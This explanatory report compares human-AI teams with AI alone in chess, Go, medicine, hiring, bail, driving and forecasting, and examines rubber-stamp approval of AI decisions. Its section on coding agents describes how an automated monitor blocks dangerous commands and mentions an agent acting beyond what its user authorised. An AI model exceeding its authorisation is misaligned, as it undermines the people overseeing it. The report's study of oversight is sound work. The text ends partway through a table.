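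Three years later the engines had caught up. At the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, with another $20,000 in prizes, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur third. Molina, posting as Ozymandias (2017) in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, calculated each entrant's performance after 20 rounds. Among those who had played more than one game, lone engines ranked first and second, and centaurs third to fifth. The gap between Zor and the best centaur was half a point, less than one would expect from luck over 20 games. Most games were drawn. One entrant, quoted in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum thread about the tournament's few wins, thought no human could suggest anything the engines wouldn't already find.

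In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published during the Ultimate Challenge, Kasparov was still confident that a human-machine team with the right operator could beat the best supercomputers.

### Ten wins in three years of correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines. If human judgment can add anything to an engine's play given enough time, it should do so here.

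Human players used to make a difference in correspondence chess. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and that Edwards himself won a North American event in 1996 with nine more. More recently, Edwards was still winning by looking further ahead than the engines. In one game he avoided the line that a well-known opening book recommended and engines preferred, because it won a pawn but let Black force a draw by permanently blocking the dark squares. He saw that a different move led to an endgame White could win, which was too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate.

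By the 32nd championship, two more wins than losses in the final were enough for Edwards to take the title. One of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, he spent dozens of moves provoking his opponent into pushing one pawn, as part of a four-step plan. He believed he could force the next step, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

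Edwards blames the new engines built on neural networks, and thinks the main remaining hope for humans may be slow manoeuvring of this kind.

The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Seventeen players played 136 games and drew 126 of them. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten were wins only because the former champion A. S. Dronov died during the tournament. The ten players credited with wins against him had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The following final began with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 qualified people willing to play, and Tani has proposed postponing the one after that.

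The draws show that none of these players could use their judgment to beat another well-equipped player. Every entrant had both a human and engines, so the tournament didn't test whether the human still adds anything. An engine playing alone would probably also have drawn all its games.

### Cowen, Gwern and the ten-year claim

Cowen's *Average Is Over* (2013) helped make centaur chess a popular picture of the future of work, in which people who work well with machines do well. Even then, Cowen found it hard to see a major advantage for centaurs over engines alone. By 2024 he had dropped the idea for chess, writing in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that humans had mostly chosen which program to follow when programs disagreed, and that engines had for years been too strong for this to make sense.

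Choosing between programs, the last regular job humans had in freestyle chess, has become useful again because modern engines work on quite different principles. But software now does the choosing. Google DeepMind combined up to ten versions of its chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, into a system that switched to another version when one got stuck. The system played better than AlphaZero alone.

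The pseudonymous writer Gwern had been harsher. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which Gwern argued that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade" and would have been shorter if more people had worked on engines. Gwern called it very irresponsible of Cowen and others to use centaurs to reassure people about unemployment when engines would obviously keep improving.

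The date is roughly right counting from the first big freestyle tournament in 2005 to the 2014 one, when the centaurs' lead was already small and uncertain. Counting from León to 2017 gives nearly 20 years, but no engine played alone at León. The record between 2008 and 2014 is also thin, and Ozymandias (2019) lists only a handful of prize events after the PAL series ended. The centaurs might have lost their advantage earlier than anyone noticed, or might have kept it longer with better-funded teams.

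A reader of the repost objected that one can't generalise from games with fixed options and full information to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when they liked the conclusion. This is a fair complaint about Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection. If chess is a poor guide to work, then neither the success of human-computer teams in 2005 nor their later failure is good evidence about work.

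### Go

Events moved faster in Go than in chess. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1. In 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, soon surpassed that. Gwern estimated that a human could have helped a Go program for a year at best. Lee won his one game when AlphaGo misjudged the position, so a top player working with the program might have caught such errors. Gwern thought that by the Ke Jie match, a human partner would only have made the program worse.

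This is an inference, because hardly anyone tested it. At the event where Ke lost, two Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, played each other, each alternating moves with AlphaGo as a partner. Lian's pair won. Both pairs had the same program and neither played against AlphaGo alone, so the game didn't show whether a human partner made AlphaGo's play stronger or weaker.

There is better evidence that Go players improved by studying the programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more new moves, and these were better than earlier new moves. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, but those are also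 knowledge the players didn't have before.

Something similar probably happened in chess. Kasparov notes that Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, and nobody younger did so until 1991. By 2010 players had broken Fischer's record 20 times. Kasparov credits databases of millions of games and engines that give any child a top-level opponent at home. Tournaments ban engines during play, so these players competed without their help.

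So people can gain from AI without making decisions together with it. This both supports and weakens the case for a collaboration-only rule. A physician who studies the software's answers might become a better reviewer, but a hospital could also offer that training while leaving the decisions to the software.

### What games can tell us about work

Unlike most studies of work, chess allows a direct contest between a human-computer team and the computer alone. For some years after Deep Blue, these teams, called centaurs, were stronger than the computer alone, which shows that a human can add strength to a machine that is already better than any human. That advantage can disappear as the machine improves, even if no human gets worse.

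The players in human-computer teams were enthusiasts who chose to take part, knew their engines' weaknesses, had an hour or more for each game and could win thousands of dollars. An insurance physician with a queue of refusals to sign has none of these advantages. If even keen volunteers eventually stopped adding anything to the engines' play, it seems optimistic to expect more from employees whom a law requires to take part.

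A chess engine can see the whole board, whereas medical software may never learn that a patient mentioned a numb leg on the phone. The private knowledge of centaurs (human-computer teams) was mostly about their opponents, such as which engine would enter the same losing structure again, and it won them a few games. In jobs where the person learns a lot that never reaches the software, human help may stay useful for longer than it did in chess. Reading a standard scan with no other information about the patient is closer to chess.

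Draws make the comparison harder still. Two strong players can both make small mistakes and still draw, so the result hides the difference between them. Suppose centaurs were slightly better than engines and scored 51% against them, a lead of about seven Elo points. With 89% of games drawn, a rate Molina reported during the 2017 event, it would take roughly 1,050 games to distinguish that score from chance. Medicine has no equivalent of a draw, where small errors leave the result unchanged. If a physician and a program work on a million scans and the physician catches one extra tumour in every thousand, a thousand patients benefit, though a contest as short as the ones in chess would probably have shown no difference.

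## Do human-AI teams outperform AI alone in medicine, courts and other work?

In studies outside chess, a person with AI usually does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments on written cases, pictures and texts. Researchers have also studied real patients, job applicants and defendants, but have rarely been able to test the AI by itself in those settings.

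### Two reviews of the experiments

The broadest evidence is in two reviews by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The 2024 review included only experiments that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a collaboration-only rule would require.

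*AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI, such as ChatGPT. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents search for papers, judge whether each qualified, extract the results and run the statistics. By 26 October 2026 the agents had screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, all peer-reviewed and in English. The review did not require experiments to test the AI alone, and only 54 of its 451 experiments did.

Both reviews measure gaps with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower. The table gives each average with its 95% confidence interval.

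| The team compared with | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Experiments with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of human and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The loss looks larger with generative AI, but the intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

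The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Dropping eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the loss in *AutoAnalysis* from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. If the human and the AI are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in a particular experiment, and the reviews compare the team with whichever did. This can't explain much of the loss in experiments where the AI was far ahead.

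A bigger problem for lawmakers is that results varied between experiments much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in any one hospital or court.

### Where teams do win

In the 2024 review, human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone where the human was better than the AI (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Thomas Malone, quoted in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, suggests that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

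However, this gain does little to support a collaboration-only rule. The rule has the most effect where the AI is better than people, and in those cases teams were usually less accurate than the AI alone.

Teams also did relatively well at creating things such as texts and images. They scored 0.19 above the better partner, though the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so they may have had no advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture or document while the AI fills in the routine parts. When people chose between fixed options, teams scored 0.27 below the better partner. Most laws that require a human are about choices of this kind, such as refusing insurance, dismissing a worker or detaining a defendant.

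Dividing a task between the human and the AI may also help. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned each a separate part beforehand, too few to show whether this works. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with some division of labour showed more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as an idea to test in future experiments.

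### Woodpeckers, hotel reviews and a fake AI

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) describes the experiment in which people and AI together identified 90% of birds correctly. The experiment shows how much a team's result can depend on what the person knows about the AI. Its 225 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each spent about 15 minutes labelling 30 bird photographs, satellite images or hotel reviews.

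The researchers simulated the AI using answers they had set in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one difficult group and one of five from another. Its overall accuracy was 73% (22 of 30), although the researchers told participants it was 90%. Some participants worked without the AI, some saw its answers, and others saw its answers plus a warning on the difficult items stating how often the AI was right about that type.

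One difficult group contained two similar kinds of woodpecker. People without the AI could tell them apart fairly well, but people who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse because they trusted it. The warnings reversed this drop in accuracy, and only the warned participants beat both the AI and people working alone.

The warnings helped less when people had to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so always choosing the opposite answer on these would have given the right answer about four times in five. Yet the warned group did no better on these reviews than the other participants. Their overall accuracy improved because they followed the AI more on the ordinary reviews, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

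People were most accurate on the satellite images, getting about 90% right on their own, but the AI didn't significantly help them. A stronger human therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger team.

These tasks were short, and the answers had no real consequences. The fake AI's mistakes also fell into groups that the researchers could describe in a sentence, which is about the easiest case for a human partner. *AutoAnalysis* excludes experiments with fake AI, so it would not have included this one.

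### Doctors with language models

Medicine has some of the most useful trials because several scored the AI on the same cases as the doctors. They use written case summaries, called vignettes, and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six patients. The cases had never been published, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

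Four other trials had a similar design. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested decisions about treatment. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, first gave participants 20 hours of training in using AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and criticised both. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used complex kidney cases and a newer model, GPT-5. The trials used different scoring, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

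| Task and model | Clinicians | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 | 92 | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Diagnosis in Pakistan, GPT-4o | 58 | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 that criticises the doctor's analysis | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 97 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Clinicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the five studies. In the treatment trial and the one by Everett and colleagues, the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. The treatment trial had only 25 answers from the AI alone, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Its graders also gave credit for good points without deducting for bad ones, which rewards long answers.

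The kidney trial shows most clearly how the accuracy was lost. Clinicians gave their own diagnoses first and then saw GPT-5's. Of the 178 first answers that were wrong when GPT-5 was right, clinicians corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. GPT-5 rarely misled them, since only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong.

Clinicians rejected 93 correct suggestions from GPT-5 and, judging from these numbers, kept at most 68 correct answers of their own when GPT-5 was wrong. At most about 42% of their overrides were therefore right, but a team must be right in more than half of its overrides to beat software that is more accurate than its human members. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that recognising a correct suggestion may now be a bigger bottleneck than the model's accuracy.

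The way people and AI worked together made a difference. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 diagnosis trial, and without AI their doctors scored nearly the same as the doctors in that trial. Ordinary access to the AI had barely narrowed the gap between doctors and the AI alone, but their redesigned GPT-4 closed more than half of it. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, though chance could explain that difference.

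The order also affected the AI, which was supposed to list its diagnoses independently. Across 58 cases checked by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the doctor did. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as a second opinion may therefore be seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

Wider reviews of medicine agree that teams seldom beat the AI, but they have less evidence to draw on. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, found that teams rarely beat both partners and that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only two studies with comparable scores for diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians with AI scored about 5 points higher on average than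 those without, but in a new setting they could plausibly score anywhere from 32 points lower to 41 points higher.

### Who asks the patient the questions

Vignettes favour the AI because a clinician has already questioned the patient and decided which facts matter. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned against treating their trial as evidence that models should diagnose without a physician.

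Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The models alone, given the whole scenario, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Part of the difference is that a model in a conversation has only the information the user types.

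A law that forbids clinics to use AI without a doctor rules out patients consulting the software directly. That may be much less accurate than "AI alone" in a vignette trial. A clinic could narrow the gap with software that asks better questions, or by having a nurse take the history.

Doctors may also notice things the model doesn't. In the Pakistani trial, physicians with AI outscored the AI alone in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% may be due to chance, though, since even a group that does worse overall will score higher on some cases.

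AI does not beat doctors at everything. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary, the models did better than people in a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

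Newer models have done better. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians and AI on 150 primary care cases. The highest-scoring model got 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of tests and examinations, and physicians got 66.9. Graders judged 20.7% of the physicians' plans poor or very poor, against 4.7% of that model's. The physicians and AI worked separately, so these scores don't show how well they would have done together.

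### Patients in Kenya, Nigeria and Sweden

Trials with real patients usually have no AI-alone group. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics over about 12 weeks. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. For about half of the officers, a language model read the patient's record during the visit and raised a red alert if it classified something as wrong or harmful. The officers could ignore the alert.

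Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, failure was slightly less likely with the AI, but chance could explain the difference. The AI did improve the officers' notes and written treatment plans.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated about 92% of the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest, and the experts thought that 71.6% of these responses were unjustified. These ratings suggest that the officers may have made decisions worse by not following the AI, but the experts judged the cases afterwards and had not examined the patients.

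In a study at two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). A physician at the clinic saw the same patients. Academic physicians who later read a selection of the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of the conditions tested. The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. According to the World Bank's version of the paper, they followed recommendations that matched the physician's decision only slightly more often than those that didn't.

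The reviewers who read only the notes saw about the same information as the model, so when they prefer the AI's answer, they may be missing the same facts as the model. Scores on vignettes could have this weakness too, and may therefore overstate how much accuracy a hospital loses by letting a doctor overrule the software.

The Swedish mammography trial by Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), with about 106,000 women, is the largest medical trial described here and found one of the clearest benefits. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer, and one radiologist read most scans while two read the riskiest. Screening with the software found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the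 difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, according to the medical news site ecancer.

The trial is good evidence for screening with software and one radiologist instead of two radiologists. But a radiologist read every scan, so we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the software's results. They did if the software alone would have found 75% of the cancers, but if it would have found 85%, they missed some by dismissing correct warnings. The software alone might also have called back many more healthy women, which would be a reason to keep the radiologist even if a few more cancers were missed.

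A hospital bound by a collaboration-only rule couldn't run a live trial in which AI alone diagnoses some patients. It could, however, record the software's reading before the radiologist sees the scan, then check both readings against the cancers found later. A legislature that wants to know how its rule affects accuracy could require hospitals to do this.

### Managers and judges who overrule the software

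Employers and courts have produced longer records of overrides than medicine has. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

After the companies began testing applicants, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's ranking ended up with workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had mostly overruled the test because of something useful they learned in interviews, the workers they hired that way should have stayed longer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that many of the exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

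The study followed managers making real hires over long periods, which is far more realistic than an hour of judging vignettes. It had no AI-alone group because none of the companies hired people based on the test alone, so the researchers had to infer how much discretion worsened hiring by comparing managers. Employers also care about more than how long a worker stays, and a manager might accept a shorter stay from someone who is better with customers.

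Bail is harder to study because when a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime or missed the court date. To address this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the fact that courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random. Some judges release far more people than others, and the outcomes of the people they release help to show what would have happened to similar defendants whom stricter judges detained.

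"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

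This is the best evidence outside games that some people can improve on software that is better than most of their colleagues. It also shows why a general rule works badly here. A law that requires a judge to decide gives every judge the same power, and formal qualifications don't show which judges are among the 10% who improve on the algorithm. A court could measure the results of each judge's overrides over several years and discourage those who do badly from departing from the algorithm, but judges would probably see that as an attack on their independence.

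The figures depend on estimates for people who were never released, which is a real weakness. The algorithm was also fairly simple by today's standards. A more capable system might detect some of what the best judges notice, in which case fewer judges would outperform it.

### Driving and forecasting without a human

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of AI acting alone where mistakes can kill. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. The analysis is the company's own, but it covers several years of driving on real streets.

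This comparison is between AI alone and humans alone. No group had a person and the software share the driving, so we can't tell whether a trained driver behind the wheel would make Waymo's cars even safer. The result still matters for a rule mandating human-AI collaboration, because a law requiring a human to make each driving decision would bring the cars' safety record closer to that of ordinary driving.

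That same month, California suspended Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing. Software can therefore be much safer on average and still make mistakes that a person would catch. A remote supervisor might intervene in such cases, but that would not satisfy a collaboration-only rule.

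Forecasting can be scored clearly, though it involves no supervisor and no danger. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, runs contests for people and AI systems. Nobody knows the answers when the questions open, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it.

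*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

The comparison did not include a mixed team of people and bots. Averaging their forecasts would probably add little, because Byun and Wilder found a large overlap between human and GPT-5 errors. Forecasters with information the bots lack could still contribute.

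Bots have improved so quickly that the rest of the evidence may be out of date. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review alone can take as long as the bots took to close a 20-point gap. Many of the teams in its average worked with models that companies have since replaced, and some of the people who outperformed the AI then may no longer do so.

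## Do the people who are required to decide really decide?

People who are required to decide often don't. Most experiments on human-AI teams gave people a handful of cases and told them their answers were being studied. A physician who signs an insurer's refusals all day works under very different conditions. At the few companies whose records have become public, people approved nearly everything the software proposed. Approving machine decisions without judging them satisfies any law that requires only a signature.

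### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose an insurer's software drafts refusals and a physician must approve each one. The software can write refusals far faster than anyone can read them, so the insurer has to hire more physicians or get each physician to work faster.

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Former employees told ProPublica that company doctors then signed off on refusing the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. PXDX only matched claims against a list, so rubber-stamping doesn't require sophisticated AI.

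Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that patients had already received their care before the review. A former executive found that stated purpose hard to believe, because Cigna had been paying these claims before it built the system.

One of the patients, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one requires a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal, so appeals could correct few of the mistakes its doctors missed.

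Time pressure also makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a Wharton experiment in which people accepted an AI's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would do so. For example, tripling odds of three to one would raise the rate from 75% to 90%.

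Errors are also easier to miss when software is good, because reviewers seldom find any and stop expecting to. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which people searched cluttered pictures, similar to airport baggage scans, for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer whose software is right 99% of the time is looking for errors as rare as the tools in the second case.

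People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people relied increasingly on software that simply gave them answers. They became worse at noticing even obvious errors when the software later gave wrong guidance.

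This seems to contradict the medical studies that counted overrides, in which doctors rejected many correct suggestions. But those doctors had given their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. A physician who starts from a drafted refusal has not yet given an answer.

The reviewer may also have nothing to check the draft against. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent to them for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. Longer, better-written drafts don't solve this. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives the example of a police analyst who checks an AI-written summary of evidence. To notice an omission, the analyst has to know or work out what the summary should have contained, which means doing the work the software was supposed to save.

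Relins and Birks think review works better with older, single-purpose software. If a program only estimates the chance that two photographs show the same person, an officer can weigh that estimate against other evidence, such as where the suspect was that day. Their argument is strongest for summaries and reports, and weaker for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as court citations.

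Finally, disagreeing with the software can have consequences for the reviewer. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Nevada planned to investigate each time a referee revised the software's ruling on unemployment benefits. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted, and that staff who didn't risked discipline. There is less experimental evidence on penalties than on time pressure or automation bias, but a physician may agree with the software, even without being biased toward it, if disagreeing puts their job at risk.

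### When software asks for permission all day

The largest body of data on approvals comes from programming. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task in many steps. By default it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, which is close to what a collaboration-only rule would require. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

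A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands are harmless. To test whether people were reading the commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a separate AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

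The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%). Adding a human to the automated check would therefore have raised the success rate by about half a percentage point, and would have required interrupting somebody for every command.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and programmers may look harder when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits if people believe that its agent needs fewer interruptions. The automated check does worse on subtler cases. In March it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

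Many users had already stopped approving actions one at a time. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that automatically approve certain commands, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for individuals and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Programmers who keep the default therefore supervise the AI (on the loop) instead of approving each action (in the loop).

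Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent erodes the abilities that supervision requires. The user has to follow the agent's plan, reasoning and use of other software, which it produces faster than anyone can read, while also trying to get a job done. Programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct once it passes automated tests.

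Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the problem could reinforce itself, though they don't show that this has happened. Developers often train models on people's approval, and a tired user approves whatever is confident and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, the next model will learn to write more confident, skimmable summaries, and its users will check even less.

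They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions. But some of Anthropic's data look like adaptation. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have decided that watching and stepping in is a better use of their attention than approving every step. A collaboration-only rule would forbid them to work that way.

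### Approving strikes in a war

Military targeting requires many decisions in very little time. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery says that the American military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. If ten people each worked a 12-hour shift to review a day's targets, each target would get about seven minutes of one person's time, including the time needed to find out what the target was.

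The neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that the debate about keeping humans in the loop is a distraction. Maoz is concerned about an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what the person overseeing it can understand before approving a strike. For example, the software might rank a warehouse as the top target because it predicts that a fire there would spread to nearby flats and block a road. An officer who sees only a valid target and a high chance of success would approve the strike without knowing what it was meant to achieve.

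The essay *Measure what the machine does not what it means* replies to Maoz by citing a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. The American commander for the region has confirmed that the military used AI tools to process intelligence in that campaign, though this doesn't establish that AI chose the school. The case supports Maoz's conclusion that a human's presence is a weak safeguard, but it fits less well with the reason Maoz gives, because a reviewer could have seen the sports field without understanding a machine's intentions, given a picture from another source and enough time to look at it.

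Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that people who defend human control usually have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to report an American missile launch detected by a computer, and it turned out to be a false alarm. He had one alarm to consider, from a system that rarely raised them. Someone reviewing a thousand targets is in a position more like that of the Cigna doctors.

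Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* disputes this picture. It argues that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers still review the targets and commanders still make the final decision. Several separate checks are much better than one person's approval, but they only help if each person has time to make them. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, expects that people working at machine speed will bundle decisions and defer too much to the AI. Cigna's doctors bundled decisions when they refused 50 claims at a time.

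### What is the human there to do?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers rarely say why they want a human in a decision, which makes it impossible to tell whether the human is doing the job. They identify nine roles that lawmakers might intend the human to fill. The right-hand column of the table shows whether a reviewer who approves everything without reading it could still fill each one.

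| Role | What the human is for | Could a rubber-stamper fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors, bias and cases that a general rule doesn't fit | No |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | Only by making up reasons afterwards |
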